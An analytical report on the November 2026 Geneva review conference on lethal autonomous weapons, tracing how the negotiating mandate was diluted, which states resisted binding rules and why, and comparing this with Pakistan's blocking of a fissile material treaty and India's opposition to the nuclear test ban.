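*Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the review conference's agenda on the Monday. Delegates were making statements on the main subject by Tuesday, so the dispute did not take up the whole conference, as some had feared it would. The drafting later moved behind closed doors. Another dispute over who could attend broke out on the final day, when several states outside the convention protested at their exclusion from the negotiations and the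 Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Early in the week, a clear majority of states supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states preferred a one-year deadline. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a negotiating mandate.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the last two days:

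| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | All the operative parts in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law and add rules "where appropriate" |
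| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Square brackets mark words that at least one delegation has not accepted. A state can easily put text in brackets because it need not offer a better version or explain its objection at length. The other states must then make concessions to get the words accepted. In these talks, the majority made repeated concessions on the status of the instrument, and the brackets came off only when little in the text was left to dispute.

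Press reports support parts of this account. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) quotes the phrase "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures" from a draft Reuters saw on the Friday, and the phrase matches the Friday afternoon version. The same article reports that Russia repeatedly took the floor that day to raise objections and propose minor amendments, while Russian and American delegates crowded around the Swiss chair, Julien Thöni. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, the newspaper's sources described this behaviour as deliberate filibustering. The final wording, "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", is not in dispute.

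The evidence for two details is weaker. Løvold writes that Russia "reportedly" objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 text, and that the head of its delegation "reportedly" insisted that Moscow had not sent instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Instructions are a government's orders to its diplomats about what they may accept, and a delegate without them can't be persuaded because they have no authority to agree. Løvold calls this a two-level game, after the political scientist Robert Putnam's idea that negotiators bargain at home and abroad at the same time, so a diplomat constrained at home can sometimes get more abroad. The claim may have been literally true, but the proposal to negotiate had been public before the conference opened and Moscow had all week to reply, so the lack of instructions by Friday night was most likely deliberate.

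It is less clear how much the United States was to blame. Løvold names both countries in the headline, but diplomats who spoke to the Guardian said the Americans, unlike the Russians, had been looking for a way to a consensus statement. In all the accounts, Washington did not want to commit to binding rules, and it suggested taking five years to sort out a mandate. But in the reports of the last hours, only Russia objects to the 2:00 text. Since Russia was going to refuse anyway, the United States never had to show whether it would have accepted "negotiate".

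Several other governments were in a similar position. The Guardian listed South Korea, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom, France and Germany as preferring a non-binding agreement, but it also reported that European and NATO states were generally willing to support a new protocol. Either some governments accept a protocol in principle but resist a commitment now, or the Guardian put them in both groups by mistake. It also listed China as willing to support a protocol, whereas a Russian institute had described Beijing as opposed two years earlier.

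### The objectors' reasons and the replies

Russia and the United States say that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and India and Turkey supported this view in September. Every party agrees that the law applies, but supporters of a treaty answer that it was not designed for targeting decisions made by machines. Commanders and courts would therefore have to guess what it requires of, for example, a drone that picks its own target from a crowd. The objectors could reply that new rules might set the wrong limits, or be read as permitting whatever they leave out.

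If existing law were enough, the objectors should lose very little from a text that merely wrote it down. The Friday afternoon draft came close to this, since its main aim was to "specify" and "codify" the law, with new rules only where appropriate. Russia did not accept even the weaker versions that followed. A government can sincerely believe that the law suffices and still dislike codification, because writing a rule down settles disputes about its meaning, possibly against that government. Still, the argument that existing law is enough explains the resistance to new prohibitions much better than it explains the resistance to the word "negotiate".

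The American case for voluntary norms is partly that guidelines are quicker to agree on and easier to change as the technology changes, and that the states that have the weapons may be more willing to accept them. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who took part in the work on the bans on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that autonomous weapons need binding law and that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. But the main military powers didn't take part in negotiating either ban, so the bans are better evidence of how fast a treaty can be drafted than of whether those powers would agree to one. The CCW's record with voluntary measures also gives the American case little support, because the parties have had non-binding principles since 2019 and were still arguing seven years later over whether to say anything more specific.

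Russia's argument has also changed. In 2017 it considered the subject too speculative because no working examples existed. In a 2024 working paper described by the legal news service Jurist, it instead said that the Group had to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests within the consensus framework. It cited the paper again at the review conference. Brazil's delegate told the 2026 conference that autonomous weapons are "already in use and being further developed". The Associated Press is more cautious, reporting activists' view that drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet in widespread use. Russia has moved from objecting that the weapons were too far off to objecting that they are too important for national defence, but its position on a treaty has stayed the same. How much the objecting states had to lose depends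 on how advanced their programmes are.

### Was the outcome a step forward?

The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA, 2026) called the mandate "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" and said the parties had agreed to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Thöni and the ministry pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass was half full or half empty, according to the Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. In den Bosch had already said in March that states would realistically miss that deadline.

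Sputnik's *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, has the most positive headline, which translates as "Countries agree to draw up an agreement regulating lethal autonomous weapons within two years". It mentions disagreements between states, but not Russia's part in them. According to the report, Thöni explained that the next stage will clarify which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which it merely allows states to regulate. Prohibitions would therefore remain a subject for discussion, although the word was dropped from the mandate overnight.

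The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the result watered down. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International said that the parties were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, complained that they would be talking for a fourteenth year, which is correct if the count runs from the first meeting in 2014 through 2027.

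The critics' case looks a little different when the Group's successive mandates are set side by side:

| Decision | The Group's task |
|---|---|
| 2016 | "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" |
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

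The object of the Group's mandate has become more definite each time, from options to measures to elements to an instrument, and the Swiss can fairly call that progress. But it has taken ten years, and whether the result will be binding is as open as it was in 2016. Under the new mandate, the Group will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties will decide on the form only after that.

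The campaigners probably make too much of the loss of "negotiate". A mandate to "elaborate" can lead to a treaty. In 2009 the UN General Assembly called a conference to "elaborate a legally binding instrument" on the arms trade, which produced the Arms Trade Treaty. An "instrument" can also turn out to be binding. In 2002 the CCW parties told an earlier expert group to "negotiate an instrument" on explosive remnants of war without saying whether it would be binding, and a year later they adopted it as a binding protocol. A mandate to "negotiate" guarantees very little. The CCW parties agreed in 2007 to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions, and those talks failed in 2011. The more important loss was the agreement that the outcome should be a protocol, which the delegates gave up on Friday night, before the argument over "negotiate" ended.

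The conference adopted a final document containing a mandate, although the proposal for a treaty mandate failed, so the Guardian's report that the talks "collapsed" was inaccurate. The newspaper's claim that the CCW had passed no new laws regulating weapons for 30 years holds only if one excludes the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, which mainly deals with clearing up after a conflict. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, many more than the 66 parties that had been ready in August to negotiate on the Group's own text. Both counts come from a campaign, but press reports of about 100 states agree with the larger one.

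Løvold correctly concludes that Russia and the United States each keep a veto over binding rules in the CCW, but every other party does too. A government that wants to stop a protocol can still object to an agenda in 2027, to the Group's recommendation in 2028 or to the protocol itself. Some supporters of a protocol are already looking at a process outside the convention.

### The methods

- Procedural hostage-taking. A state withholds consent to something routine, such as an agenda or a speaking order, until it gets a concession. This happened in March 2022 and three times in November 2026. It is the easiest method to see, because the objector has to do it openly, and other opponents of the treaty may refuse to go along.
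- Dilution of wording. A state asks for small changes and puts brackets around the rest, most effectively near a deadline. It is hard to trace afterwards, since much of it happens in closed meetings and the final text carries no record of who removed what.
- Deferral. States postpone the decision that matters, ration the days available for talks or propose a longer timetable. The United States and several of its allies can support this without ever voting against a treaty, and an objector that expects its weapons to improve gains from each extra year.
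- Claimed lack of instructions. A delegation says that its capital has not authorised it to agree. Outsiders can seldom check this, and the evidence for it in 2026 is second-hand.

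## Were the states that blocked autonomous weapons rules behind in the technology?

Russia objected more often than any other state in Geneva and is far behind the United States and China in frontier AI, which fits the idea that laggards block rules. But the United States also resisted binding rules, and nearly every state that wants them is behind in AI too. The answer also depends on how one measures a lag, because a country with weak general AI models can still build, sell and use many weapons with autonomous functions.

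### Three measures of capability

The United States leads in frontier AI. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable new models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and 3 from Europe. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters Epoch knew of and China about 15%, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries, including Russia, Israel and India. Both sets of figures are more than a year old, and Epoch's omits clusters that governments or companies keep secret, but the order of the countries is not in doubt.

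A lead in frontier AI matters less for today's weapons than one might expect. A drone can recognise a tank using a small model on a cheap chip. Its maker needs good images of tanks, a factory and opportunities to test the weapon, and a country at war has plenty of those opportunities.

Weapons production is harder to compare, because no public register counts autonomous weapons. Autonomy is often a software setting that an outsider can't see, and the same drone may have a human pilot one day and none the next. Total arms exports are a rough substitute, and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and dive into it, are a closer one. Israel has sold one called the Harpy since the 1990s. It homes in on radar signals without an operator choosing the particular radar, and its buyers include China and India. The United States has more money to spend on such weapons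 than any other country. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomy in its 2026 budget and set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

Combat use is the measure most open to exaggeration, because many reports treat all drones as autonomous weapons. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) cites a New York Times report that drones have made tanks and helicopters largely obsolete at the front in Ukraine. Most of those drones have human pilots. Ukraine counted more than 6,000 long-range Russian drones in July 2025, but most such drones fly to coordinates set before launch, so they do not select their targets either.

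The evidence on Israel has the same problem. Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* quotes campaigners on the harm from Israel's reported use of autonomous weapons and AI tools in Gaza. The best-known of those tools, Lavender, marked people as suspected militants, and officers then approved the strikes, according to the Israeli magazine +972. The officers' checks may have been cursory, but a system that recommends targets to people is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense.

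The table uses SIPRI's figures for exports of all major arms:

| State | Frontier AI | Share of world arms exports, 2020–24 | Recent combat use of drones and loitering munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leader | 43% | Long record of strikes by piloted drones |
| China | About seven months behind | 5.9% | No major war since 1979 |
| Russia | Far behind | 7.8% | Very heavy, in Ukraine |
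| Israel | Far behind | 3.1% | Heavy, in Gaza and elsewhere |
| India | Far behind | Under 1% | Brief, against Pakistan in May 2025 |

Russia and Israel are therefore behind on one measure and among the most experienced states on another. India is behind on all three, though it was the world's second-largest arms importer in those years and can buy much of what it does not make.

### How states voted in the General Assembly

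Votes in the UN General Assembly record each government's position by name, which the consensus talks in Geneva do not. The Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023:

| Year | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4: Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | 11: China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Turkey, United Arab Emirates |
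| 2024 | 166 | 3: Belarus, North Korea, Russia | 15: China, Estonia, Fiji, India, Iran, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey, Ukraine |
| 2025 | 164 | 6: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 7: Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
| 2026 | 163 | – | – |

The names come from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The 2026 figure is the headline count in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That count does not identify the opponents, so only the first three votes help show who objected.

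Votes in favour rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024, mainly because more states voted. 26 members did not vote in 2023, compared with only 9 in 2024. Among states that did vote, the share in favour barely changed, at 91% in 2023, 90% in 2024 and 93% in 2025.

Eight states voted against at least one of the three resolutions, and seven of them (88%) lag well behind the United States and China in frontier AI. But 191 of the 193 UN members (99%) lag that far behind, so knowing that a state lags is almost no help in predicting its vote. Only 7 of those 191 voted against any of the resolutions. Counting abstentions as well, 26 states withheld their support at least once.

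Arms production predicts the votes somewhat better. The United States, Russia and Israel, which all voted no in 2025, made about 54% of world arms exports in 2020–24. The Singapore broadcaster Channel NewsAsia also blamed the weak outcome of November 2026 on big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. But France, the second-largest exporter, voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions and did not oppose or abstain on the 2025 one. Interest in military AI does not separate the two sides either. A caption in Arab News' *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023) describes all four of that year's opponents as actively looking to use AI for military purposes, but so were the United States, Britain and France, which voted yes that year.

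Changes in individual votes are more informative. The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 and no in 2025, although it had not fallen behind in AI. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* connects the change with Donald Trump's re-election. India moved the other way, from a no in 2023 to an abstention in 2024. In 2025 it was not among the opponents or abstainers, so it either voted yes or did not vote. India was as far behind in frontier AI in 2025 as in 2023.

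Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine were among the states that abstained in 2024. All but Romania border Russia, and Romania borders Ukraine. The three Baltic states and Poland also decided in 2025 to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. These governments probably feared losing weapons they might soon need against Russia, and their standing in AI had little to do with their votes.

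### What a vote for the resolution was worth

Voting yes committed a government to very little. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW's parties to work towards completing a set of elements "with a view to future negotiations", and encouraged further exchanges. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called the resolution a "modest approach" and expressed regret that it did not launch treaty talks. The United States opposed a binding instrument in 2018 and 2021 but still voted yes in 2023 and 2024.

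A vote against the resolution could also reflect a dispute over the forum. The 2024 resolution created a new forum under the UN, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). It led to informal consultations in May 2025, which 96 states attended. The 2025 resolution did not mandate another round, and eight of the previous year's 15 abstainers, including India, neither abstained nor objected. One would expect this change if some of them disliked a second set of talks alongside the CCW. That dislike would not explain India's vote against the 2023 resolution, which mainly asked the UN Secretary-General for a report and sought governments' views.

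In 2025 the Assembly voted by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Britain and France had supported the 2023 and 2024 resolutions on autonomous weapons, which demanded much less of them, but voted no when the text covered weapons at the centre of their own defence. This suggests that a state's objections depend on what it stands to lose, whether or not it is behind in the technology.

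The other resolution, on military AI in general, set up informal discussions in Geneva. Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes both resolutions as pioneering efforts to understand the consequences of military AI. The resolution on military AI imposed no rules, so the burden of following rules does not easily explain the opposition. The five governments either feared where the discussions would lead or objected to the UN holding them at all.

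### How many states want binding rules

Published counts of supporters range from 70 to 163 because they measure different things:

| What the states supported | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The General Assembly's resolution | 163 | 2026 |
| A binding instrument in general | 130 | September 2026 |
| A binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one | 98 | November 2026 |
| Negotiations based on the Geneva expert group's text | 76, of which 70 are CCW parties | September 2026 |

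The second and fourth rows come from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the campaign Stop Killer Robots. The campaign itself counted the 98 states that support or are open to a binding instrument, at the review conference in November. Oddly, that is fewer than the number listed as supporting one outright. The larger number includes every state that has expressed support since the monitoring began, many of them outside the CCW. The 98 may include only the convention's parties, in which case it would be 77% of them.

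The 70 parties willing to negotiate on the text make up 55% of the convention's membership. Willingness to negotiate on the text is the most demanding of the four tests because it meant accepting a particular draft. Some of these states had not explicitly supported a binding instrument, so not all of the 76 are committed to a treaty.

Most states that have neither advanced AI nor a large arms industry support rules on autonomous weapons. The African members of the CCW back a binding instrument as a group, and the 2025 resolution's sponsors included Barbados, Kiribati, Sierra Leone, Tonga and Vanuatu. These states would give up nothing they have, and they are more likely to face such weapons than to own them.

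Pakistan only partly fits the idea that states block rules on technologies in which they lag. It is behind India in most military technology, yet it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013 and voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024. It has, however, blocked talks on nuclear material, apparently because India has more. Pakistan may treat the two differently because limits on nuclear material would preserve a lead India already has, while a ban on autonomous weapons could stop India from gaining a new one.

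Support for a legal instrument is weaker among the states that speak most. Automated Decision Research identified 26 countries that made five or more statements at the March 2026 session, with Russia making the most. Thirteen supported a legal instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. That is half in favour, compared with two-thirds of all UN members. Some of that gap may exist because objectors need to speak more often, contesting a draft sentence by sentence, than delegations that are content with it.

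### Russia

Russia is the most likely example of a state that blocked the rules because it was behind, but other motives fit its behaviour better. Reports of the November talks do not describe it asking for exemptions, later deadlines or access to technology, as a state that wanted time to catch up probably would. It is also less far behind in autonomous weapons than in frontier AI, since it already makes loitering munitions and has more experience of fighting with drones than almost any other country.

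Russia's other votes suggest a broader dislike of humanitarian bans on weapons. In 2025 it cast the only vote against a resolution supporting the mine ban treaty. The resolution passed by 159 to 1, with 19 abstentions. Russia is not behind in landmines, so a technology lag doesn't explain that vote. Fear of setting a precedent would explain its objections to both the mine ban and autonomous weapons rules, but so would a wish to keep weapons it is using in Ukraine.

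Russia doesn't oppose every arms treaty. In 2008, Russia and China introduced a draft treaty against placing weapons in outer space, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly urged work on an updated version by 123 votes to 52. The United States has by far the most satellites and launches, so in space Russia has responded to being behind by proposing rules. Critics point out that the draft would barely restrict ground-launched anti-satellite weapons, which Russia has tested. Russia seems to support limits that would restrict its rivals more than itself, and strict rules on autonomous weapons could put it at a serious disadvantage in a war it is now fighting.

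Russia's behavior also fits a concern for its standing as a great power. It wants the subject kept in the CCW, where no one can outvote it, and it spent the opening of the review conference fighting over the EU's role. There is no good evidence that Russia was using its block to gain something elsewhere. Its one clear demand, a speaking rule for observers, had more to do with its dispute with Europe.

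### The United States

The American case shows that states leading in the technology can block rules too. The United States leads in frontier AI and arms exports, yet at the November conference it proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The only lagging-state motive that applies to it is fear of a precedent, which leading states can share. A more convincing explanation is that a state that expects to win a race gains less from an agreement that treats all states equally.

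American policy has also changed faster than American capability. Under President Biden, the United States opposed a treaty but voted for the Assembly's resolutions. Under President Trump, it voted against all three of the 2025 resolutions on military uses of AI, and diplomats said its position in Geneva hardened during 2026. A change of government could change its position again. The country's technological lead is therefore a poor predictor of how it will act in any particular year, although no recent administration has accepted binding rules on these weapons.

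### Israel and India

Israel's general AI models are well behind American ones, but it has sold weapons with autonomous functions for three decades. Rules could hurt its existing products and customers, so its large stake in the technology didn't depend on any hope of catching up in general AI. It abstained in 2023 and 2024 and voted no in 2025, the same year the United States did. One version of The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* listed Israel, Russia and the United States as opposed in its headline.

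The timing raises the possibility that Israel or the United States found it easier to object alongside the other. In the same Assembly session, they were the only two states to vote against a general resolution on preventing an arms race in space. But close allies often vote alike, and Israel had its own reasons to object. Protecting its arms industry is a sufficient explanation, and the public record can be explained without a deal with Washington.

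Of all the objectors, India best fits the theory that states block rules to keep room to catch up. It is behind on all three measures, has a large army and a government trying to build a domestic arms industry, and faces a better-armed rival in China. In Geneva in 2021, it rejected a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Its programme is serious but incomplete, as the theory predicts.

But India has become less obstructive without catching up and without any known concession. Stanciuc reports that two EU diplomats gave Politico a list of governments that resisted binding rules alongside Russia in November 2026, and India was not on it. India did argue in September that existing law was enough. It may have let others object in November because Russia was going to do so anyway. Whether India still wants room to catch up would become clearer if Russia and the United States dropped their objections.

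### China

China is often listed as a supporter of a ban and often as an opponent, with some basis for both. In April 2018 it said it wanted a protocol banning the *use* of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which would leave states free to develop and produce them. Its definition was also very narrow, covering only weapons that are lethal, work without any human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn and expand their functions on their own. In 2022 China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which have these characteristics, and acceptable ones.

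Hardly any army would want a weapon it could not switch off, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China could therefore accept a ban on such weapons without giving up anything it is likely to build. It abstained on all three Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons. It neither voted against the 2025 resolution on military AI in general nor abstained on it.

Reports of the November conference do not name China among the states holding up the text. Automated Decision Research counts 26 countries as the most active speakers in March but names only 25, and China is not among them. China has had little need to object while Russia and the United States do so. Its low profile could mean that it relies on them for cover or that it doesn't mind much either way. Its position is consistent with wanting to catch up with the United States before accepting limits, and the narrow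 definition would serve that aim well. But the same position would suit any large producer equally well.

### Allies and small states

Diplomats listed the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel as resisting rules on autonomous weapons. These six and Russia all have substantial military industries, and all but the United States trail the leader in frontier AI. This partly supports the prediction that blockers would be countries with serious programmes that are some way behind. It fits equally well with the explanation that states resist rules on weapons they make, and the United States' resistance favours this second explanation because it is not behind.

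Five of the seven are also American allies. Britain, South Korea and Japan voted for the Assembly's resolutions in 2023 and 2024, so anyone relying on votes would count them as supporters. Accounts of the allies' resistance in the negotiations come largely from unnamed diplomats, who had an interest in spreading the blame. The allies may share the American view, be following Washington's lead, or have weapons programmes of their own to protect. Turkey has an obvious programme to protect. UN experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones used in Libya could attack without a data link to their operator, although the report didn't establish that they had done so.

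Among the small states that voted no, loyalty to Russia would explain the votes of Belarus, Mali and Niger better than any plan to build autonomous weapons. Belarus is a close ally of Russia and voted with it every time. Mali relied on Russian mercenaries when it voted no in 2023, but it voted yes a year later. Niger's new military government was also turning to Russia when the country opposed the 2023 resolution in committee, according to the United Nations. Niger then abstained in the full Assembly and voted yes in 2024. Support that ends within a year can't give Russia much diplomatic cover. Burundi voted yes twice before it voted no, and its reasons are unclear.

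None of these small states appears in accounts of who held up the Geneva talks. North Korea could not have done so, because it is not a party to the CCW. A small ally could still matter if the larger objectors gave way. Belarus has no reason to object as long as Russia does so openly, so the record cannot show whether Belarus would object if Russia stopped.

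## What happened when weaker states blocked earlier arms agreements?

The autonomous weapons talks are still running, so it is too early to tell whether the objectors have delayed a treaty or prevented one. Older disputes over nuclear, conventional and biological weapons provide a longer record. In two of them, a state with a smaller nuclear programme objected to a treaty that would have kept it behind its rivals. The other objectors had different reasons, and the United States caused one of the longest stoppages.

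### Pakistan and the ban on making bomb material

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Since the 1990s most governments have wanted the Conference on Disarmament to negotiate a treaty banning further production of it for weapons. In 1995 Gerald Shannon, Canada's ambassador, drafted a negotiating mandate that every member could accept because it left open whether the treaty would also cover existing stocks. Pakistan objects mostly because the mandate doesn't settle that question.

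A treaty banning new production of fissile material would change very little for the oldest nuclear powers. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from an international panel of independent experts, puts the plutonium in weapons or available for weapons at about 88 tonnes in Russia and 38 tonnes in the United States. India and Pakistan have less than a tonne each and are still producing more. In a 2025 statement to the UN General Assembly's arms committee, Pakistan described the treaty as a "cost-free endeavour" for its main advocates.

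Whether the ban would hurt Pakistan against India depends on which of them would produce faster without it. Suppose the larger state has 10 units of material and the smaller one has 5:

| Ten years later | Larger state | Smaller state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty in force, no new production | 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
| No treaty, each makes 1 unit a year | 20 | 15 | 1.3 |
| No treaty, the larger makes 3 a year and the smaller 1 | 40 | 15 | 2.7 |

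The treaty would hold the smaller state at half its rival's stock indefinitely. For the smaller state, this is worse than a race in which it keeps pace but better than one it loses. Pakistan should therefore object only if it expects to keep up with India, and its production suggests that it does. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) counts four plutonium production reactors in Pakistan. India runs one and reportedly plans another, according to IPFM's *Countries*. The two countries have similar numbers of finished warheads. SIPRI's estimates for early 2026 are about 190 for India (reported by the Deccan Chronicle) and about 170 for Pakistan (reported by The Tribune).

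India looks much further ahead if one counts the plutonium it has separated from the spent fuel of power reactors. IPFM estimates this at 9.9 tonnes, give or take 5.3, compared with 0.7 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium. International inspectors assume that one bomb takes about 8 kilograms, so the power-reactor stock would be enough for between 575 and 1,900 bombs. India could keep all of it under a treaty that ignored existing stocks. CISS (2026), a Pakistani strategic studies institute, calls India's 18 tonnes of plutonium and enriched uranium a "latent capacity" for several thousand warheads.

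That figure assumes India would turn everything into weapons. About a third of the material is uranium, which India is thought to enrich to only 30–45%, mainly for submarine reactors. IPFM doesn't count the power-reactor plutonium as directly available for weapons because India uses it as reactor fuel. Pakistan made its enriched uranium for bombs, and outsiders estimate that it has roughly five tonnes. Pakistan may therefore not be behind India in material ready for weapons today, but the treaty would take away its ability to respond if India converted its reserve.

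Pakistan did not object at first. On 29 May 2009 the Conference adopted its first programme of work since 1998, and Acheson (2009), in *The Conference on Disarmament in 2009*, describes applause and champagne. The new Obama administration had made this possible by dropping the previous American position that a ban on bomb material could not be verified. Under the Conference on Disarmament's *Decision for the establishment of a Programme of Work* (2009), one working group would negotiate the ban, while three others would only discuss nuclear disarmament, weapons in space, and assurances that nuclear weapons would not be used against states without them. The decision applied only to that year's session.

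The Conference still had to agree, again by consensus, on a timetable and chairs for the groups. Pakistan wanted no chairs from the five permanent members of the Security Council, members of military alliances, countries under another state's nuclear protection or states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The last condition excluded Pakistan itself as well as India. The presidents of the session included these conditions in their first proposals, but Pakistan and China still had reservations. China's ambassador compared the unclear terms to a "time bomb" in the foundations of a building.

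In August the Conference's president, Caroline Millar of Australia, offered a merged text explicitly limited to 2009, as both had asked. Pakistan then asked for equal time for all four subjects and for language on equal security. A draft of 27 August added "undiminished security for all" but left out the equal time. Pakistan refused again. On 31 August the Conference moved on to its annual report, and the programme of work lapsed without any negotiating sessions.

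Pakistan's ambassador, Zamir Akram, said that month that Pakistan had accepted the programme in good faith, despite difficulties with the text, and expected progress on all four subjects (UN Geneva, 2009). Britain replied that the policy question was already settled and that Pakistan was obstructing a practical matter, while Japan observed that the Conference could not implement its own consensus decision (UN Geneva, 2009). Contrary to Britain's reply, the procedural demand did affect policy, because a timetable that gave the bomb-material treaty only a quarter of the meetings would have slowed it considerably.

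Since 2010 Pakistan has openly objected to negotiations on the ban. In 2025 it said that a treaty covering only future production would "perpetuate asymmetries" and that the 2009 programme could not be the basis for any future work. For years it had let the Assembly's annual resolution recall that programme, but in 2025 it voted against the paragraph that did so. A bargain might once have been possible. In 2008 the United States arranged for India to import nuclear fuel despite being outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let India save its own uranium for weapons. Acheson reports that Pakistan hinted it would like a similar deal, though observers thought it was highly unlikely to get one.

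Pakistan is the closest historical example of a state that blocks a rule to keep room to catch up. It has a serious programme, it names its rival's lead as the reason, and it hinted at what it would accept in return for agreeing. But in February 2024, according to the Indian outlet Top Indian News (2024), Pakistan blocked a programme of work that India had proposed as president, even though the programme left out the bomb-material treaty. That looks more like rivalry with India than an attempt to keep room to catch up.

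Pakistan is also right that it isn't the only obstacle. According to Dawn, Akram told the General Assembly's arms committee that the Conference had no consensus on nuclear disarmament or security guarantees either. Acheson adds that when the United States changed its position in 2009, it exposed opponents of the treaty who had hidden behind Washington.

The Conference now holds discussions but not negotiations, and 31 years after the Shannon mandate, negotiations on the treaty have not begun. In a 2022 decision, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026), the Conference recognised a "longstanding impasse" on starting negotiations. The Conference on Disarmament (2025) reported that it had re-established five subsidiary bodies, which held informal meetings on the agenda. Pakistan took over the last presidency of the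 2026 session, which includes drafting the annual report, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

### India and the nuclear test ban

India was in much the same position in 1996 as Pakistan was later. It had tested one nuclear device, in 1974, while the five recognised nuclear powers had carried out more than 2,000 tests between them. A ban on all tests would have left those five with decades of data they could use to maintain and refine their designs by computer, while India would have had data from only one test.

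India said it objected to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty because the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm by any date. It also objected to being on the list of states that had to ratify before the ban could take effect, which it saw as pressure to join. Both complaints were probably sincere, and Indian governments had called for disarmament since the 1950s. But India also wanted to be able to test. It had prepared a test in 1995 but put it off after American satellites spotted the work. In May 1998 it exploded five nuclear devices, which signing the treaty would have ruled out. A new government had come to power two months earlier, so the tests do not prove what the negotiators intended in 1996.

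In August 1996 India refused to let the Conference on Disarmament adopt the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty or send it to the UN General Assembly. That stopped the Conference, but its consensus rule does not bind the Assembly, where any member state can propose a resolution. After establishing that support for the treaty was nearly universal, Australia sent the text to the Assembly's president and asked to reopen the session. On 10 September the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Only Bhutan and Libya joined India in voting against it.

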